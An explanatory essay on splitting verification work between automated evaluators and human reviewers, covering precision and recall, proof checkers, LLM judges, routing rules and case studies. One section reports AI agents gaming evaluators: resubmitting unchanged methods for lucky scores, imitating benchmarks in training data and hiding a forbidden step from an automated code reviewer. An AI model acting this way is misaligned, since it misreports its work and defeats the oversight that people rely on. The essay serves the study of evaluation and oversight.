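# Dividing Verification Work Between Automated Evaluators and Human Reviewers

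## Why human checking is scarce, and how checking is measured

Verification means establishing that an output or action is sound before anyone relies on it. An editor does this for a manuscript, a second radiologist for a scan, and a programmer for a colleague's code change. AI systems now produce text, code and actions faster than people can check them, so organisations leave most of the checking to automated evaluators, which are programs that judge outputs or actions. Examples include test suites, proof checkers, trained classifiers and LLM judges. An LLM judge is a large language model that assesses what another program, often another language model, has produced. Reviewers are people who check items and can accept, reject or correct them. They see only some of the items, so someone has to decide which ones to send them.

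### Machine output and reading time

Code review used to keep up with code writing without anyone having to plan for it. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* (2026) attributes this to senior engineers being able to read code faster than junior engineers could write it. Coding agents, which write and edit programs with little supervision, now produce code faster than engineers can read it. *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) reports that the number of changes per developer at Meta rose 51% in a year, while the share reviewed within a day fell.

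The amount a machine can write depends on chips and electricity, and both are growing. *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn* (Rijo, 2026) reports that traffic through the interface that lets outside programs use Google's models grew 40% in three months, to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute. (A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of an English word.) Adults in the study *No Correlation Between Articulation Speed and Silent Reading Rate* read silently at 252 words a minute. At that pace, it would take about 95 million people, reading without a pause, to read all of this one company's traffic once. Nobody needs to read all of it, so the comparison only gives a sense of scale. The 252-word rate is also for people following a short text, who don't have to look for errors in it.

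*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) models the gap between the cost of automating a task and the cost of verifying the result. The first falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow, but the second still depends on human time and on how long it takes to see whether the result was any good. When automation is cheap and verification is expensive, a firm can produce work that it cannot afford to check, and competition pushes it to use that work anyway. The model also suggests that chat, images and short pieces of code caught on first because a person can judge them in seconds. The model is theoretical, and its most contestable premise is that human limits will keep checking expensive, since good tools can shorten a check.

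According to *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* (2026), a paper on scientific publishing, filtering lasts only while the total work of checking stays within the reviewers' capacity. This capacity, or review budget, is the number of items they can check or hours they can spend checking in a given period. If the budget is B hours and each of N items takes c hours to check, reviewers keep up as long as c × N ≤ B. AI raises N, and it can also raise c, because reviewers now have to look for invented citations and for code that does not do what the accompanying text describes.

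The best evidence that human checking already limits output comes from software firms. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, followed about 700 firms as they adopted coding agents at different dates. In the August version of the paper, agents raised the lines of code written by 30%, but the estimates ruled out a rise of more than 12% in finished work. Reviews took longer, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, found a much larger gap between code written and software released among more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Agents that work alongside a developer raised lines of code by 741%, requests to merge a change by 65%, and releases by only 20%. Demirer and colleagues infer a human bottleneck from this pattern, but review is only one of the human steps between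 writing code and releasing it. Chen and Stratton's evidence is more direct because they observed the reviews themselves.

Raising B is slow. Woodruff (2026), in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News*, summarises the November revision of Chen and Stratton's paper as finding that 82.8% of reviews came from someone who already knew the code. Capacity therefore depends on how many people understand each part of a system, and a new hire doesn't understand any of it yet. Catalini and colleagues also worry about the longer run, because people become competent checkers by doing routine work for some years, and firms are automating routine work at entry level.

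### Simon on attention

Herbert Simon made the general point long before these tools existed, in his 1971 essay "Designing Organizations for an Information-Rich World". He argued that information uses up the attention of whoever receives it, so "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention", and people have to ration the little they have (extracts in Conversable Economist, 2015). On this view, most of the cost of information falls on whoever receives it. Simon suggested that friends work out what the *New York Times* cost them with their reading time included.

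Organisations often buy the wrong remedy. *Useful thoughts on attention and information overload from 1971* (Caulfield, 2018) reproduces Simon's example of a foreign office whose teletypes fell behind whenever world affairs were busy. The office replaced them with line printers of far greater capacity, apparently without anyone asking whether the minister and the staff could deal with the extra dispatches.

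Simon's test for a new computer or department was whether it takes in more information than it gives out, or "if it listens and thinks more than it speaks". According to *Information and Attention*, a designer should therefore start with how much information the system will allow to be withheld from everyone else. An automated evaluator that reads 10,000 items and passes a few hundred to reviewers meets the test. One that attaches a page of comments to every item fails it, because reviewers have to read the comments as well as the items.

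Withholding is also risky, because the system will hold back some of what the recipient needed to see. A small example shows how to count both the saving and the loss.

### The measures, in one example

An example batch contains 10,000 items, such as code changes, letters to customers or the actions of an AI agent, and 100 of them are faulty. The base rate, which is the share of items that are faulty before any check, is 1%. An automated evaluator checks every item and flags 90% of the faulty ones and 5% of the sound ones. A flag marks an item as possibly faulty. The evaluator escalates every flagged item, meaning that it passes the item to a reviewer.

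| | Faulty | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 495 | 585 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,405 | 9,415 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A false alarm is a flag on a sound item, and a miss is a faulty item that the evaluator does not flag. Here there are 495 false alarms and 10 misses. Recall is the share of faulty items that the evaluator flags, which is 90 out of 100, or 90%. Precision is the share of flagged items that are faulty, which is 90 out of 585, or 15.4%.

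Newcomers tend to find the last figure suspicious. The evaluator wrongly flags only one sound item in twenty, and yet more than five flags in six are false. The reason is that sound items outnumber faulty ones by 99 to one, so a small fraction of the sound items is a larger pile than nearly all of the faulty ones. With base rate b, recall r, and a share f of sound items flagged:

precision = r × b / (r × b + f × (1 − b))

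If one item in ten were faulty, the same evaluator would have a precision of 67%. With one faulty item in a thousand, its precision would drop to about 1.8%. So when the system that produces the items improves, a smaller share of the evaluator's flags are correct, even though the evaluator hasn't changed. A long run of false alarms also wears down the people who answer them, an effect known as alarm fatigue. Overall accuracy doesn't help in judging such an evaluator, because this one is correct on 95% of the items, while a program that never flagged anything would be correct on 99%.

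At five minutes an item, the 585 flags take about 49 hours to review, and all 10,000 items would take 833 hours. Five minutes is only enough to read about 1,260 words once, at 252 words a minute. In a survey by Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), published in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, the median developer reported spending 6 to 10 hours a week on review. At that rate, the flags would use up the weekly reviewing time of five to eight developers, and the full set would use up that of 80 to 140.

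The evaluator has also changed how long reviewers take to find a fault. They find one for every 33 minutes of work on flagged items, compared with about one every eight hours if they read everything. In the 9,415 unflagged items, a fault turns up only once in 78 hours of work, so people rarely look there. These figures assume, unrealistically, that reviewers make no mistakes. If reviewers recognised only 80% of the faulty items they saw, the evaluator and reviewers together would catch 72 of the 100.

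Most evaluators other than tests and proof checkers give each item a score. Items that score above a threshold are flagged for a reviewer, and the rest pass. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms. Suppose a lower threshold in the example caught 97 of the faulty items but flagged 15% of the sound ones. There would be 1,582 flags, 132 hours of review and a precision of 6%. Catching the seven extra faults would take 83 more hours, or about 12 hours each. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm a missed fault would do and whether reviewers have the time.

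Teams can also choose a threshold based on workload. The goal for Meta's Diff Risk Score, a model trained to predict whether a code change will cause trouble in production, is the highest recall for a given percentage of changes flagged. Adams and colleagues give the example of flagging 10% of changes and catching 60% of those that cause an incident. Precision would then depend on how common incidents are, at 6% if one change in a hundred caused an incident and 0.6% if one in a thousand did.

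### Three ways to divide the work

The 10,000-item example divides the work by item. The evaluator checks every item, and people check the ones it escalates. Meta's review system, RADAR, divides code review the same way, approving some low-risk changes without a human reviewer and routing riskier ones to people. The risk threshold depends on how much Meta trusts the source of the change. By default, only the 5% of human-written changes with the lowest risk scores qualify for automatic approval. For automated sources with a good safety record, the half with the lowest risk scores can qualify, subject to further checks.

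Dividing by item saves the most reviewing time but relies most heavily on the evaluator. Its scores have to rank the faulty items near the top, including kinds of fault that its builders never thought of, because no person will look at the items it passes. The severity of the misses matters as well as their number. Ten misses among 9,415 items may be tolerable if they are typical faults, but not if the evaluator is failing to detect the worst ones.

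In a division by aspect, the machine and the person both check every item, but for different things. The machine checks syntax, formatting and known error patterns, while the person asks whether the item does what it was meant to do and whether that was worth doing. Developers report moving in this direction. Newman and colleagues asked developers how their reviewing had changed, and of the 322 who answered, 71% agreed that it had shifted towards higher-level concerns such as design and intent, while 14% disagreed. More than half (56%) said they now put more effort into verifying that a change addresses the right problem. In the researchers' interviews, some developers said they could review at that level with less worry because they trusted the AI to clear up small defects first.

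This division depends on trusting the machine to catch nearly every problem in its own aspect, since the person no longer looks there. The aspects also have to be separable, and they aren't always. One wrong comparison sign is a low-level slip, but it can defeat the purpose of a whole change. Dividing by aspect also doesn't reduce the number of items. If it cut the human share of each check from five minutes to two, the 10,000 items would still take 333 hours, nearly seven times as long as checking the flags. This may partly explain why, in Newman and colleagues' survey, developers who used AI for review reported no less difficulty in keeping up with the volume, though a survey cannot rule out that the most overloaded teams were the keenest to adopt it.

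People can also review an audit sample, which is a set of items drawn at random regardless of the automated evaluator's results. Drawing the sample requires no assumptions about the evaluator, so the findings hold even if the evaluator is bad in ways that nobody suspects. But an organisation that relies on sampling alone assumes that the evaluator's errors are rare or mild enough to tolerate, because almost all of them will fall outside the sample. In the example, an audit sample of 500 items would take about 42 hours to review, not much less than reviewing every flag. It would contain about five faulty items, whereas the flags contain 90, and there is a three in five chance that it would include none of the ten faulty items that the evaluator missed.

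Sampling is therefore a poor way to catch faults, but it is useful for measurement. Reviewers who check the flagged items learn the evaluator's precision, because they see which flags were real, but they can't learn its recall, because the faults it missed are all among the items nobody opened. The example assumes a recall of 90%, but an organisation has to estimate its own figure by having people check some of the items the evaluator passed.

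## What automated evaluators catch and what they miss

The 10,000-item example assumed an evaluator that catches 90% of faults. Actual evaluators range from programs that almost never pass a faulty item to programs that do barely better than chance. They also check for different things, and a very reliable one may check only part of what its users care about.

### Proof checkers

A proof checker checks that every step of a proof written in a formal language follows from earlier ones by fixed rules of logic. In Lean, a widely used proof checker, a core program called the kernel does this checking, so nobody has to trust the person or the AI that wrote the proof. A pass guarantees that the theorem, as written, follows from the axioms in every case it covers, which is a stronger guarantee than any other kind of evaluator gives.

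In October 2026 the company Axiom Math released a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups. A group is a collection of transformations, such as the rotations of a cube, that one can combine and reverse. Finite groups break down into simple groups roughly as molecules break down into atoms. The theorem lists all the finite simple groups. Apart from 26 exceptions, called sporadic groups, each belongs to one of three classes: alternating groups, groups of Lie type, and cyclic groups whose order is prime. According to Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026), the original proof runs to about 15,000 pages by about 100 mathematicians. Axiom's staff directed dozens of AI agents, which produced 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days.

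The kernel has checked those lines, so nobody has to read them, but a person still has to read the statement of the theorem and every definition it depends on. *Formal Abstract of the CFSG*, a slide talk by van Doorn (2019), states the classification of finite simple groups in only a few lines, but each phrase stands for a definition. Van Doorn defined most of the sporadic groups by listing generators and the equations they satisfy. Lean cannot check whether the definition labelled "sporadic" picks out the groups that mathematicians call sporadic.

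Some mistakes in a definition would show up during the proof attempt. If the list of sporadic groups left one out, the formal theorem would be false, and the agents would never finish a proof. A definition that is too broad is more dangerous. If "sporadic" accidentally covered every finite group, the theorem would be trivially true and Lean would accept a proof of a few lines.

The axioms need checking too. Van Doorn's library allowed an axiom that makes every proposition true, because the project aimed to state theorems without including their proofs. But Lean will accept any proposition in a file that uses such an axiom.

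These checks matter more when an AI writes the Lean code, because the AI may satisfy the checker without proving what was asked. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean, applies this to the 722 mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026, about 45% of which came with some Lean code. Three papers have since dropped out of the release because of a sign error, and none of them had Lean code. But the post also warns that AI-generated Lean code needs certain tests before a pass means much, and that in many cases nobody had yet run them systematically. Lean itself has had a soundness bug, a fault that could let the checker accept a false proof.

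Human readers also make mistakes when checking steps. While formalizing the classification, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues found a problem in a published proof of a key result, the Unbalanced Group Theorem, and had to prove it another way (*The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*). As Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem*, the theorem is true, but its published proof was wrong. Machines are therefore better at checking steps, but a person still has to judge whether the formal statement means what mathematicians intended.

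### Test suites and trained classifiers

In most work, there is no theorem to prove. For software, the usual substitute for a proof is a test suite, which runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected ones. A pass guarantees correct results on those inputs.

Inferring how a program will handle untested inputs requires an assumption about how the tested inputs were chosen. If testers draw them at random from the inputs the program will receive in use, a program that fails on 1% of those inputs has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests, so passing all 300 is good evidence that the failure rate is below 1%. But programmers usually test the cases they think of, and a case they forgot when writing the code is easy to forget again when writing the tests. When a coding agent writes both, the same misreading of the request can affect both. The calculation also fails if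 the program's author has seen the tests, because a program that only stores the 300 expected answers will pass them all.

A trained classifier learns from examples that people or events have labelled as sound or faulty. A pass means the new item looks more like the sound examples than the faulty ones. Its builders can measure recall on labelled items they kept out of training, but that figure applies only while new items resemble the old ones, so last year's figure may no longer hold if a new coding agent writes code differently.

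The classifier also misses whatever its labels leave out. For example, a change that never causes an incident counts as sound under Meta's Diff Risk Score, even if it makes the code harder to maintain.

### LLM judges

The user of an LLM judge describes in ordinary language what a good answer looks like, and the model returns a score or a preference, often with reasons. Because it needs no formal statement or labelled examples, it can be used on letters, summaries and research plans, for which no test suite exists. It also costs less than human review. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts the cost of a human judgement at $5 and an LLM's at a cent or less.

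A pass from an LLM judge does not guarantee that an item is good, and the same judge may score the item differently on another run. One can model each score as the item's true quality plus a bias plus random noise. If the noise has variance σ², averaging n scores for an item reduces that variance to σ²/n. Saha and colleagues improve on plain averaging by querying the judge more often about the items whose scores vary most. With a total of B queries, item i gets about B × σᵢ² / Σσⱼ² of them. In their experiments, this method reached the same worst-case error as the closest practical alternatives with almost half the queries.

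Averaging does not reduce the bias, and the mathematics of using several judges assumes there is none. *Instance-Optimal Estimation with Multiple LLM Judges on a Budget* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every judge is right on average and that the judges' errors are independent. Under those assumptions, a mixed panel has no advantage, because the best plan for each item is to spend the whole budget on the judge with the lowest product of cost and variance. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that bias and dependence can be important in practice. These are also the main reasons for wanting a second kind of judge.

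### How faults get through

An evaluator misses whatever its criterion leaves out, however accurate it is on the rest. Researchers at Arcadia Impact encountered this problem when they set AI agents to work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* reports that the metrics they gave the agents often did not capture the intent of the task. Reading the agents' work was also unreliable, because each run produced a couple of hundred proposed code changes in dense jargon, and researchers who looked through them often came away with a wrong impression.

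Adding a second evaluator helps only if it makes different mistakes. In the 10,000-item example, the evaluator missed ten faulty items. A second evaluator with the same 90% recall and independent errors would catch nine of those ten. If its errors tended to overlap with the first evaluator's and it missed half of the ten, five would remain. If it missed all the same items, all ten would remain.

There are good reasons to expect overlap between AI systems. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) considers a laboratory that uses AI agents to research whether its next model is safe, then combines their findings into one overall estimate of risk. The agents share weights, training processes and data, and their studies share assumptions and methods. Bowkis and colleagues argue that treating the findings as more independent than they are can make the estimate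 badly wrong, even if no single piece of evidence is wrong and no agent is trying to deceive anyone.

Other researchers have measured the overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third of the time expected if they had guessed randomly among three wrong options. Models from the same developer had more errors in common, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even across developers. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable, and that LLM judges favour models whose mistakes resemble their own.

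For a panel of equally noisy judges there is a simple way to express the loss. If the errors of every two judges have correlation ρ, then n judges are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, nine judges are worth 1.8, and no panel of this kind could ever be worth more than two.

Both sets of measurements come from models that have since been replaced, and findings about language models age quickly. Queen and Zou (2026), in *The shelf life of LLM findings*, retested 50 widely cited findings on 20 models released between July 2024 and September 2026. They judged that 44% of the effects had largely disappeared and another 34% had weakened. LLM judges' preference for longer answers had weakened, but a judge's preference for its own output was one of only three effects that had grown stronger. Using one model both to write and to judge is therefore more concerning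 than the original research suggested. A judge from another developer should reduce this self-preference, though Kim and colleagues' evidence suggests that it may still share many of the writing model's errors.

Automated evaluators also miss errors when the producer of an item tries to raise its score. Even honest trial and error can cause misses if the scores are noisy. If an agent submits the same work ten times and keeps the best score, normally distributed noise will make that score about 1.5 standard deviations too high on average.

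AI agents sometimes try to game automated evaluators. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, monitored 1,601 runs in which agents tried to raise safety scores, and detected cheating in 2.4% of them, or about 38 runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. Others built training data to imitate the benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automated reviewer that had to approve their code. The rate is low, but it includes only the cheating that the monitoring caught, and the experiment's designers had taken steps to prevent gaming.

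### Two results from August 2026

Chen and colleagues tested whether AI agents could repair known faults in small open models. They chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent proposed a training method, trained the small model for about half an hour, received a score and tried again.

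The score was the share of the gap to a perfect result that the method closed. A method that raised a model from 0.5 to 0.9 on a benchmark, where 1 is perfect, would have closed 80% of the gap. The researchers combined the scores from three to five benchmarks with a geometric mean, so a method that closed 90% of the gap on three benchmarks and none of it on a fourth would score zero. They also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at general tasks, and kept one benchmark hidden from the agents.

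The best methods closed between 26% of the gap (for sycophancy) and 96% (for reward hacking, which means exploiting a measure of success instead of doing what the user wants). They also beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark for all ten faults. The hidden benchmark is important evidence because the monitor that approved the agents' code was itself Claude Opus 4.8, which exposed the approvals to the shared errors described above.

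For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers each spent up to eight hours devising methods for seven of the ten faults. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. The comparison was uneven because the agents could test and revise well over a hundred methods for most faults, while the human researchers could not revise theirs. Chen and colleagues interpret the result as support for having people choose or build the benchmarks and agents search for methods.

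A second experiment, published the same month, tested whether models could judge research proposals without a benchmark. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, had Claude Opus 4.6 write 135 proposals for AI safety research and asked ten safety researchers to score them. They then asked models to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred. The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' choice on 60% of 92 pairs. Nearly all the other models scored within the range expected from guessing. Baig and colleagues estimate that another experienced researcher would match 77% of the choices.

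The human figure depends heavily on how Baig and colleagues selected the pairs. The researchers' preferences agreed 53% of the time when they scored the proposals alone, hardly more than chance. Agreement rose to 68% when Baig and colleagues let the researchers discuss the proposals in pairs and kept only the judgements they held with strong confidence. Requiring a clear difference in score raised it further. The 77% therefore describes cases on which experts tend to agree. It does not show that they were right, because nobody carried out the proposals to see which worked.

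Fable 5 did worse when both proposals in a pair answered the same question. It matched the experts on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions. Its overall rate of 60% implies that it matched them on only about a quarter of the 18 same-question pairs, where random guessing would have matched about half. Unlike the experts, the models gave weight to how well each proposal answered its question, although the instructions said not to dwell on this. Hiding the question improved their results on the same-question pairs by 17 percentage points. Swapping the order of the two proposals could also shift a model's stated probability by up to 25 points.

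A reader on the forum LessWrong objected that *TASTE* gave neither the researchers nor the models a fair chance. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion, and the models could not search the web. Fable 5 did do better with more reasoning, scoring 48% when set to reason briefly and 60% at its maximum. Baig and colleagues think future models could close the gap, but in their test Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance despite being among the best models on general agent tasks. With 92 pairs, luck can move a score by about ten points either way, so the ranking of individual models means little.

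The two August results differ mostly because their standards came from different sources. Chen and colleagues' agents could make hundreds of mistakes with little consequence because a benchmark showed which attempts had failed. In TASTE the only standard was expert opinion, which the models did not reproduce well. Organisations automating their checks should therefore expect much more from AI when outcomes can be scored than when the AI's opinion has to replace a score.

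### Are some judgements reserved for people?

Some recent results support the view that the weakness TASTE measured is temporary, and that models will overtake people here, as they have in much else. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested how well models design a series of experiments and learn from the outcomes, using eight open-ended problems in AI research. The best model, Claude Opus 5.5, matched the best human experts' result with less than half the computing power and at about a thirtieth of their cost. The advantage in computing power is uncertain, and could be anywhere from slight to fourfold. The tasks also had measurable outcomes, as Chen and colleagues' did.

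In political science, Hall and Myers (2026) found in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* that the newest models design better studies than a leading scholar's published work but mostly fail to pick better questions. Zhong, Xu and colleagues, in *IdeaTaste* (2026), seem to find the reverse in their four research areas, where models matched the broad directions researchers took but fell far behind on concrete approaches. But the two tests measure different things. IdeaTaste scores a proposal by its resemblance to what researchers went on to publish, so a model would lose marks for proposing a better idea than theirs.

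The opposing view is that some judgements belong to people however capable the models become. The usual examples are preferences, unstated intent and accountability, and each needs a separate answer.

An evaluator can't overrule a person's considered answer about what they prefer. A model may predict that answer well enough to reduce the need to ask, but the person's answer still determines whether the prediction is right. Preferences also change, so someone has to keep asking at least some of the time. The TASTE discussions suggest that preferences account for only part of what looks like taste. Differences over how to weigh importance, novelty and feasibility explained 21% of the researchers' disagreements. Another 23% came from different expectations about matters of fact, such as how widely a technique would work, and 17% came from somebody misreading the proposal. Better evidence and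 more careful reading can settle the last two kinds of disagreement, and a machine could supply both.

Unstated intent is a weaker example of what automated evaluators miss, because a capable model can usually infer what a customer meant by a vague request from context, or find out by asking. Models also miss less of it as they improve. The exception is a customer who doesn't decide what they want until they see the result. The model then has no intent to infer and has to ask the customer to choose.

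A hospital or software firm needs someone who can answer for a decision, compensate those it harms and lose a position over it. Making an automated evaluator more accurate does not make it accountable in this way, though a legislature could change who bears the liability. A person can be accountable for 10,000 items without reading each one, just as a newspaper editor can be accountable for a paper without checking every fact in it. That person needs the authority to set the criteria and stop the process, and enough knowledge of the evaluator's errors to tell when to use that authority.

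## Sending uncertain items to a person

Many automated evaluators attach a confidence score to each verdict. An organisation can accept the confident verdicts and send the doubtful ones to human reviewers, who then work on the items the evaluator is most likely to get wrong. Whether this improves the final result also depends on how well a person would do on the same items, which the confidence score does not measure.

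### The routing rule

Suppose a wrong verdict on an item costs L. The machine would get this item wrong with probability m, and a reviewer would get it wrong with probability h. Leaving the item to the machine costs m × L on average. Escalating it costs h × L, plus the cost of the reviewer's time, c. Escalation is therefore worthwhile when

m × L > h × L + c

or, after rearranging, when

m − h > c / L

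If a review costs $10 and a mistake costs $200, sending an item to a person saves money only when the reviewer is more than five percentage points less likely than the machine to get it wrong. The decision therefore depends on the reviewer's error rate as well as the machine's.

Misses and false alarms rarely cost the same, and this changes which items are worth a reviewer's time. Suppose passing a faulty item costs $1,000, while rejecting a sound one costs $50 because a coding agent has to redo the work. A review costs $10, and reviewers recognise 80% of faulty items and never reject a sound one. The average costs are then:

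| Chance that the item is faulty | Machine passes it | Machine rejects it | Reviewer decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $10 | $49.50 | $12 |
| 5% | $50 | $47.50 | $20 |
| 50% | $500 | $25 | $110 |

With these costs, human review is worthwhile only for items whose chance of being faulty is between 1.25% and 16%. The machine should therefore pass the first item, escalate the second, and reject the third without review. The third item is the most uncertain, but its 50% chance of being faulty is far above that range.

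Chow derived a simpler rule in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), a paper on pattern-recognition systems that can either classify an item or "reject" it by declining to answer. If the penalty is 1 for an error and always c for a rejection, the system should answer only when it is at least 1 − c confident. For example, if the penalty for a rejection is a tenth of the penalty for an error, the system needs at least 90% confidence to answer.

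Chow also showed how the error rate depends on the rejection rate. If a system rejects everything below 60% confidence and its operator raises the threshold slightly, the system would have got 40% of the newly rejected items wrong, so rejecting another 100 avoids 40 errors. At a threshold of 90%, rejecting another 100 avoids only ten. Adding up these steps gives the error rate from the rejection rates, without anyone having to label test items.

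The calculation works only if the system's confidence scores are calibrated, meaning they match how often it is right. Of the items it scores at 90%, it should get 90% right. The rule also gives every rejection the same penalty, as if whoever receives the rejected items were equally good at all of them.

### Learning where people do better

Reviewers find some items much harder than others, and often they struggle with the same ones as the machine. Consider three kinds of medical photograph, with invented error rates:

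| Photograph | Machine wrong | Doctor wrong | Errors avoided per 100 sent to a doctor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly blurred | 45% | 45% | 0 |
| Taken from an unusual angle | 20% | 5% | 15 |
| Clear and routine | 2% | 6% | −4 |

The machine is least certain about the blurred photographs, but the doctor cannot interpret them either. Sending the least certain cases first would use up 100 reviews without preventing any errors. The system should instead send the doctor the photographs taken from an unusual angle, even though the machine gets four out of five of those right.

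Learning to defer means using records of a person's past decisions to train a system to decide which cases it handles and which it leaves to that person. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the problem. Their paper, *Predict Responsibly* (2017), compared such a system with one that learned only when to reject. The system that learned to defer was more accurate at every rate of deferral, because it could adapt to the decision-maker's strengths and weaknesses.

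Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, proved that when all errors are equally bad and reviews are free, the best rule is to defer to the person whenever they are at least as likely to be right as the machine's best answer. This is the routing rule with c set to zero, and a review cost is easy to add.

Mozannar and Sontag show a problem with a natural way to apply the rule, which is to train one model to do the task and another to predict when the person will be right, then compare their confidence. In their example, the data contain a larger group of cases that the expert always gets right and a smaller group that a simple model could learn. The simple model cannot fit both groups, and if it trains without regard to the expert, it may fit neither. If it trains together with the deferral rule, it can ignore the larger group and learn the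 smaller one well.

Their method treats "defer" as one more answer that the model can give. For each training example, the model tries to minimise

loss = −log p(correct answer) − [person was right] × log p(defer)

where p is the share of its confidence that the model puts on an option, and the bracket equals 1 if the person was right and 0 if not. On examples the person got wrong, the model can lower its loss only by learning the answer. On the others, it can also do so by deferring. Suppose that on some type of case the likeliest answer is right with probability q and the person is right with probability a. The loss is lowest when the model gives that answer a share of q / (1 + a) and deferral a share of a / (1 + a). Deferral therefore gets the larger share exactly when the person is more likely to be right. The proof assumes a model that can represent any pattern, so a real model will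 only approximate this.

The method can also account for information the machine never receives. For instance, a doctor may know the patient's history, and past decisions will show that doctors do well on certain scans even if nothing in the scans explains why.

Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019), in *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, tested a similar idea on photographs of the back of the eye. The task was to decide whether a patient with diabetes had retinal damage serious enough to need a specialist. Individual doctors were wrong about 5.5% of the time and the algorithm about 4%. Raghu and colleagues ranked the images by the doctors' probability of error minus the algorithm's, then gave the algorithm the images on which it had the greatest advantage and left the rest to doctors. The best split lowered the error rate to about 3.5%, even though doctors had the lower probability of error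 on only about 5% of the images.

Some of that gain came from freeing up doctors' time. If the algorithm handles half the images, doctors can read each remaining image twice without doing more readings in total, and two or three doctors together make fewer mistakes than one. The comparison is still fair for an organisation that has already paid for the doctors, but the gain would be smaller if the organisation cut their hours instead.

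Ranking the images by the algorithm's uncertainty also beat both the algorithm alone and the doctors alone, though by a smaller margin. Ranking them by the true difference in error, which nobody would know in practice, did much better than ranking them by the predicted difference. Raghu and colleagues conclude that better predictions of whether the algorithm or the doctors will err might help more than further small improvements in diagnosis.

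Such predictions need unusual data. Each test image had grades from several doctors and a final grade that doctors had agreed on after discussion. Most organisations have one reviewer's verdict on each item and no separate record of the right answer. Once routing begins, reviewers also stop seeing the items that the machine handles, so the evidence on how people would judge those items gradually goes out of date. Most methods also assume that a reviewer's accuracy never changes, although *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) simulates reviewers who tire.

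### Checking facts at Google DeepMind

Routing by the machine's confidence alone is cruder than learning to defer, but it needs much less data. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested it at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences from answers by the company's Gemini models. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate, and careful human raters had already established the correct labels.

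The automated evaluator was a language model that broke a sentence into claims, searched the web for evidence and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times for each sentence. The most common verdict became its final one, and its confidence was the share of valid attempts that gave that verdict. The human participants came from an online recruitment service and had no special training in fact-checking. About five or six of them rated each sentence without help from the AI, and the majority decided.

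The researchers accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 0.62 and used the human majority otherwise. The middle row of this table follows from the other two:

| AI confidence | Sentences | AI correct | Human majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.62 or lower | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92% | 82% |
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |

People were less accurate than the AI overall. Their accuracy also fell on the sentences that were difficult for the AI, but by much less than the AI's did. On the 280 sentences they took over, people were 10.8 percentage points more accurate than the AI, which is about 30 more correct verdicts. This raised accuracy across all 1,918 sentences from 87.7% to 89.3%.

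The gain was small, but it took little human work. Participants rated about 25 sentences an hour, so 5.5 ratings for each of the 280 sentences took roughly 61 hours, or two hours for each additional correct verdict. Having people rate everything took about 420 hours and gave a worse result than the AI alone. Two hours per additional correct verdict might be reasonable for a test set that a company will use to evaluate many models, but hardly for a casual answer that one person will read.

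The best threshold also depends on the reviewers. Jain and colleagues later repeated the test with participants from the same pool, who by then had more practice. Individual raters' average accuracy on the full set rose from 75.1% to 82.7%, and the combination reached 90.3% at the same threshold. It could be worth escalating more sentences to more skilled raters, but the same threshold might send less skilled raters sentences that the AI would have judged better.

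### One radiologist or two

European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every screening mammogram, an X-ray of the breast. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) cites a meta-analysis in which a second reading found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reading, or one extra cancer for about every 2,270 additional readings. Many countries are short of radiologists. If a machine could identify the scans likely to contain a cancer, radiologists could do most of their second readings on those scans.

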